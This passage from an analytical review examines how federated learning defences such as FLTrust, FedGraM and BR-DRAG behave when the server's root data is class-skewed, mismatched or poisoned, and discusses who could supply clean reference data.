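and rejects the models with the lowest scores. On the most strongly non-IID version of Fashion-MNIST, with a fifth of the clients malicious, accuracy was above 70% under both versions of the attack. It was about 40% with Bulyan, a defence that builds on Krum.

Huang and colleagues used the benchmarks' full test sets of 10,000 images as reference data, but found no significant difference when they used 1,000. They also warn that honest models may have low confidence early in training, when the server most needs a reliable test. However, confidence has little effect on $D$ in the formula as written. For a model with a confidence of 0.9 whose class counts on 1,000 images have a standard deviation of 20 (so $B$ is 0.05), halving the confidence lowers $D$ by about 5%, while halving $B$ lowers it by almost half.

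Neither FedGraM nor REFD compares a model's predictions with the correct labels, which only help the server choose a balanced set of images. A client that swaps threes and sixes can produce a model that separates the classes well, predicts them in equal numbers and is confident about all of them, so both defences might accept it. The experiments don't show whether they would. Huang and colleagues did not test REFD against ordinary label flipping. Wu and colleagues tested FedGraM against it, but with only a tenth of the clients malicious, the attack did little harm. On moderately non-IID CIFAR-10, FedGraM reached 71.7% accuracy and plain averaging reached 71.3%.

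### When the classes are out of proportion

To test a poorly matched root dataset, Cao and colleagues took a growing share of its 100 examples from a single class and divided the rest evenly among the others. The table shows FLTrust's error rate on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the clients malicious in the attacks:

| Share of the root data from one class | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
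| No attack | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Label flipping | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| Tailored attack | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

At a share of 0.1, the server's images are split evenly among the classes. At 0.6, the server has 60 images of one class and four or five of each of the others. The model still performs well without an attack, but the tailored attack more than triples its error rate. At 0.8, the model does no better than guessing even when every client is honest.

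The way FLTrust assigns trust explains much of this. Suppose an untrained network gives all ten classes equal probability, and the features it extracts from different classes are equally long and at right angles. Let $q_c$ be the share of class $c$ in a client's data and $r_c$ its share in the root data. The cosine between the client's last-layer update and the reference is then

$$\frac{\sum_c q_c r_c}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}$$

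With a balanced root set, any client that holds a single class has a cosine score of 0.32. If 60% of the root data comes from one class, a client that holds only that class scores 0.98, while a client that holds only one of the other classes scores 0.07. The server then gives the second client less than a thirteenth of the first client's weight. A malicious client that scores 0.2 would count almost three times as much as the second client, even though the second client is honest.

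If the root data has no examples of a class, an honest client that holds only that class scores zero. In a real network the features of different classes overlap, so the score may well be negative. Each root example trains the model to give the missing class a lower probability, while the client's examples raise it. The server then rejects the only client that could teach the model this class.

A trial run without attackers may not reveal that the root data is too skewed toward one class. On Fashion-MNIST, with 60% of the root data from one class, FLTrust's error rate was 0.15 without an attack and 0.90 under the tailored attack. On CH-MNIST, a set of tissue images from patients with colorectal cancer, the rates were 0.13 and 0.89. On smartphone motion data with the same share from one class, the error rate under the tailored attack was only 0.09. FLTrust remained usable in all six test settings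 when one class made up 40% of the root data, but how far above 40% the share could go before it failed depended on the task and the attack.

*XFED* (2026), which presents an attack that needs no coordination between malicious clients, confirms the general pattern on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records. As the root data became more biased, FLTrust's accuracy without an attack fell and the attack did more damage.

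BR-DRAG may cope better with missing classes because it corrects divergent updates instead of discarding them. With three classes removed from its root data, its accuracy fell but stayed above that of FLTrust with a complete root set. The severity of this test is unclear because the paper's text places it on CIFAR-100, where three classes are 3% of the total, but the figure caption names CIFAR-10, where they are 30%. FedGraM also needs reference data that covers every class. With half or fewer of the classes, it withstood some attacks but failed against another on all three datasets.

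### Data from a different source

Changing the proportions of the classes is a mild form of mismatch. Cao and colleagues took every root dataset, including the biased ones, from the same benchmark data as the clients' examples, and then removed those examples from the clients' share. Wu and colleagues did the same, and Huang and colleagues used the benchmarks' own test sets. The server's images therefore came from the same collection as the clients' and followed the same labelling rules. A real public dataset would rarely match so well. A hospital's scans may come from a different machine than the public dataset's, and its doctors may use different criteria to distinguish two diagnoses.

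According to *FL-OA*, root data usually differs from the data on clients' devices, which pulls the reference away from honest updates and makes malicious ones harder to detect. Its method changes how clients train so that honest updates diverge less from one another. This may help with differences among clients, but it cannot add missing kinds of examples to the root data.

Mai and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. Their model did little or no better than guessing when the server used its 900 loosely matched images only to filter updates. This is discouraging, but training also started from random weights and most of the clients were malicious, so the mismatch was not the only difficulty.

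Perifanis and Pavlidis tested a smaller mismatch in their sketch experiment. All the drawings came from the same online game, but the root set was a random sample and the clients received the drawings on which the starting model had the highest loss. That model classified 90.3% of the clients' training drawings correctly, compared with 97.7% of a general test set. FLTrust still suppressed most of the backdoor, so it can tolerate root examples that are easier than the clients' examples, at least when most of the network is frozen.

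*DART* (2025) describes experiments in which the server held CIFAR-10 images while the clients trained on CIFAR-100, and the other way round. But the server used its images to help the model cope with blurred or noisy images, not to detect malicious clients. The two datasets are also closely related, because both come from the same larger set of web images.

### Poisoned root data

A server that relies on poisoned data will favour the wrong clients, much as a compromised pretrained model would spread its backdoor to honest clients. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if its root dataset is poisoned, which could happen if the data comes from the internet or an insider tampers with it. But they argue that the dataset is small enough for a company to have its employees create and label it.

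This is a good solution where employees can do the labelling, but mistakes matter more in a small set. Suppose a balanced root set of 100 digits contains ten threes, and an insider relabels all ten as eights. Under the same idealised conditions as before, an honest client that holds only threes has a cosine of −0.04 with the reference, so FLTrust ignores it. A malicious client that labels its threes as eights has a cosine of 0.32, the same as an honest client that holds only one of the other digits. FedGraM's reference set has one image per class, so a single bad image leaves the server with no good data for that class.

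In one test of BR-DRAG, up to 10% of the root data (300 of 3,000 examples) was corrupted. Accuracy fell as the corrupted share rose, but at 5%, BR-DRAG was still about as accurate as FLTrust with clean data. The corruption was noise, which should do less harm than labels chosen to protect a particular attack.

*Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* recommends removing duplicates and outliers, using software to flag labels that are probably wrong, and reinspecting the data from time to time. Software is more likely to catch accidental errors than examples an attacker has designed to look normal. Inspecting 100 examples by hand is more practical than inspecting 3,000, which is an advantage of FLTrust's smaller set.

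### Who can supply the data

Clean data can take almost no effort to get if the server can keep some from earlier training, as in the sketch experiment. Labelling a hundred digits or animal photographs is also easy. Clean data is much harder to get in medicine, where a specialist has to label each image and patients may have to agree to its use.

Cao and colleagues divided 4,000 tissue images for training among 40 clients, an average of 100 each. FLTrust's root dataset also had 100 images. The server therefore needed as much labelled medical data for its "small" root set as a typical client had, which supports the objection by Gabrielli and colleagues that such a server is really an extra client.

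Many researchers consider even a small clean dataset hard to obtain. *FL-OA* cites privacy and regulation, and *FedAMM* (Gai, Wang and colleagues) cites concerns about infringing clients' privacy. *Cellular Traffic Prediction via Byzantine-robust Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2025) cites the difficulty of obtaining root data in large distributed systems. Each paper uses the objection to motivate a different defence, so it deserves some caution. A company can have its own staff type sentences or label public photographs without violating its clients' privacy. The objection is strongest when the only suitable examples are the clients' private records.

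Huang and colleagues argue that attackers may lack real data, and give the example of a study of a rare disease. The organisers may not know who has the disease, and patients may want to take part anonymously for fear of higher insurance premiums or of not being hired. A server would have as much trouble as an attacker collecting real records. It could ask for volunteers, but people willing to share their records may differ from those who are not, and the root data would then match the clients' data less well.

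Synthetic data avoids some of these problems. *GuardFed* (2025) states that a single server often cannot collect enough clean data, so it generates artificial table rows instead. It uses a Gaussian copula, which models the distribution of each column separately and then how the columns vary together. This suits records such as income or age better than medical scans. Fitting the model still requires real records, or reliable statistics about them, and the artificial rows will reproduce any bias in that source.

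Wu and colleagues suggest two other sources for the few images FedGraM needs. A data owner could act as the server and use its own examples, or all the clients could contribute to a shared public set. A specialist hospital acting as the server might have plenty of scans of one disease and hardly any of another, and this kind of imbalance weakened FLTrust. If all clients contribute, malicious ones can submit poisoned examples, so the server also needs a trustworthy way to check the contributions.
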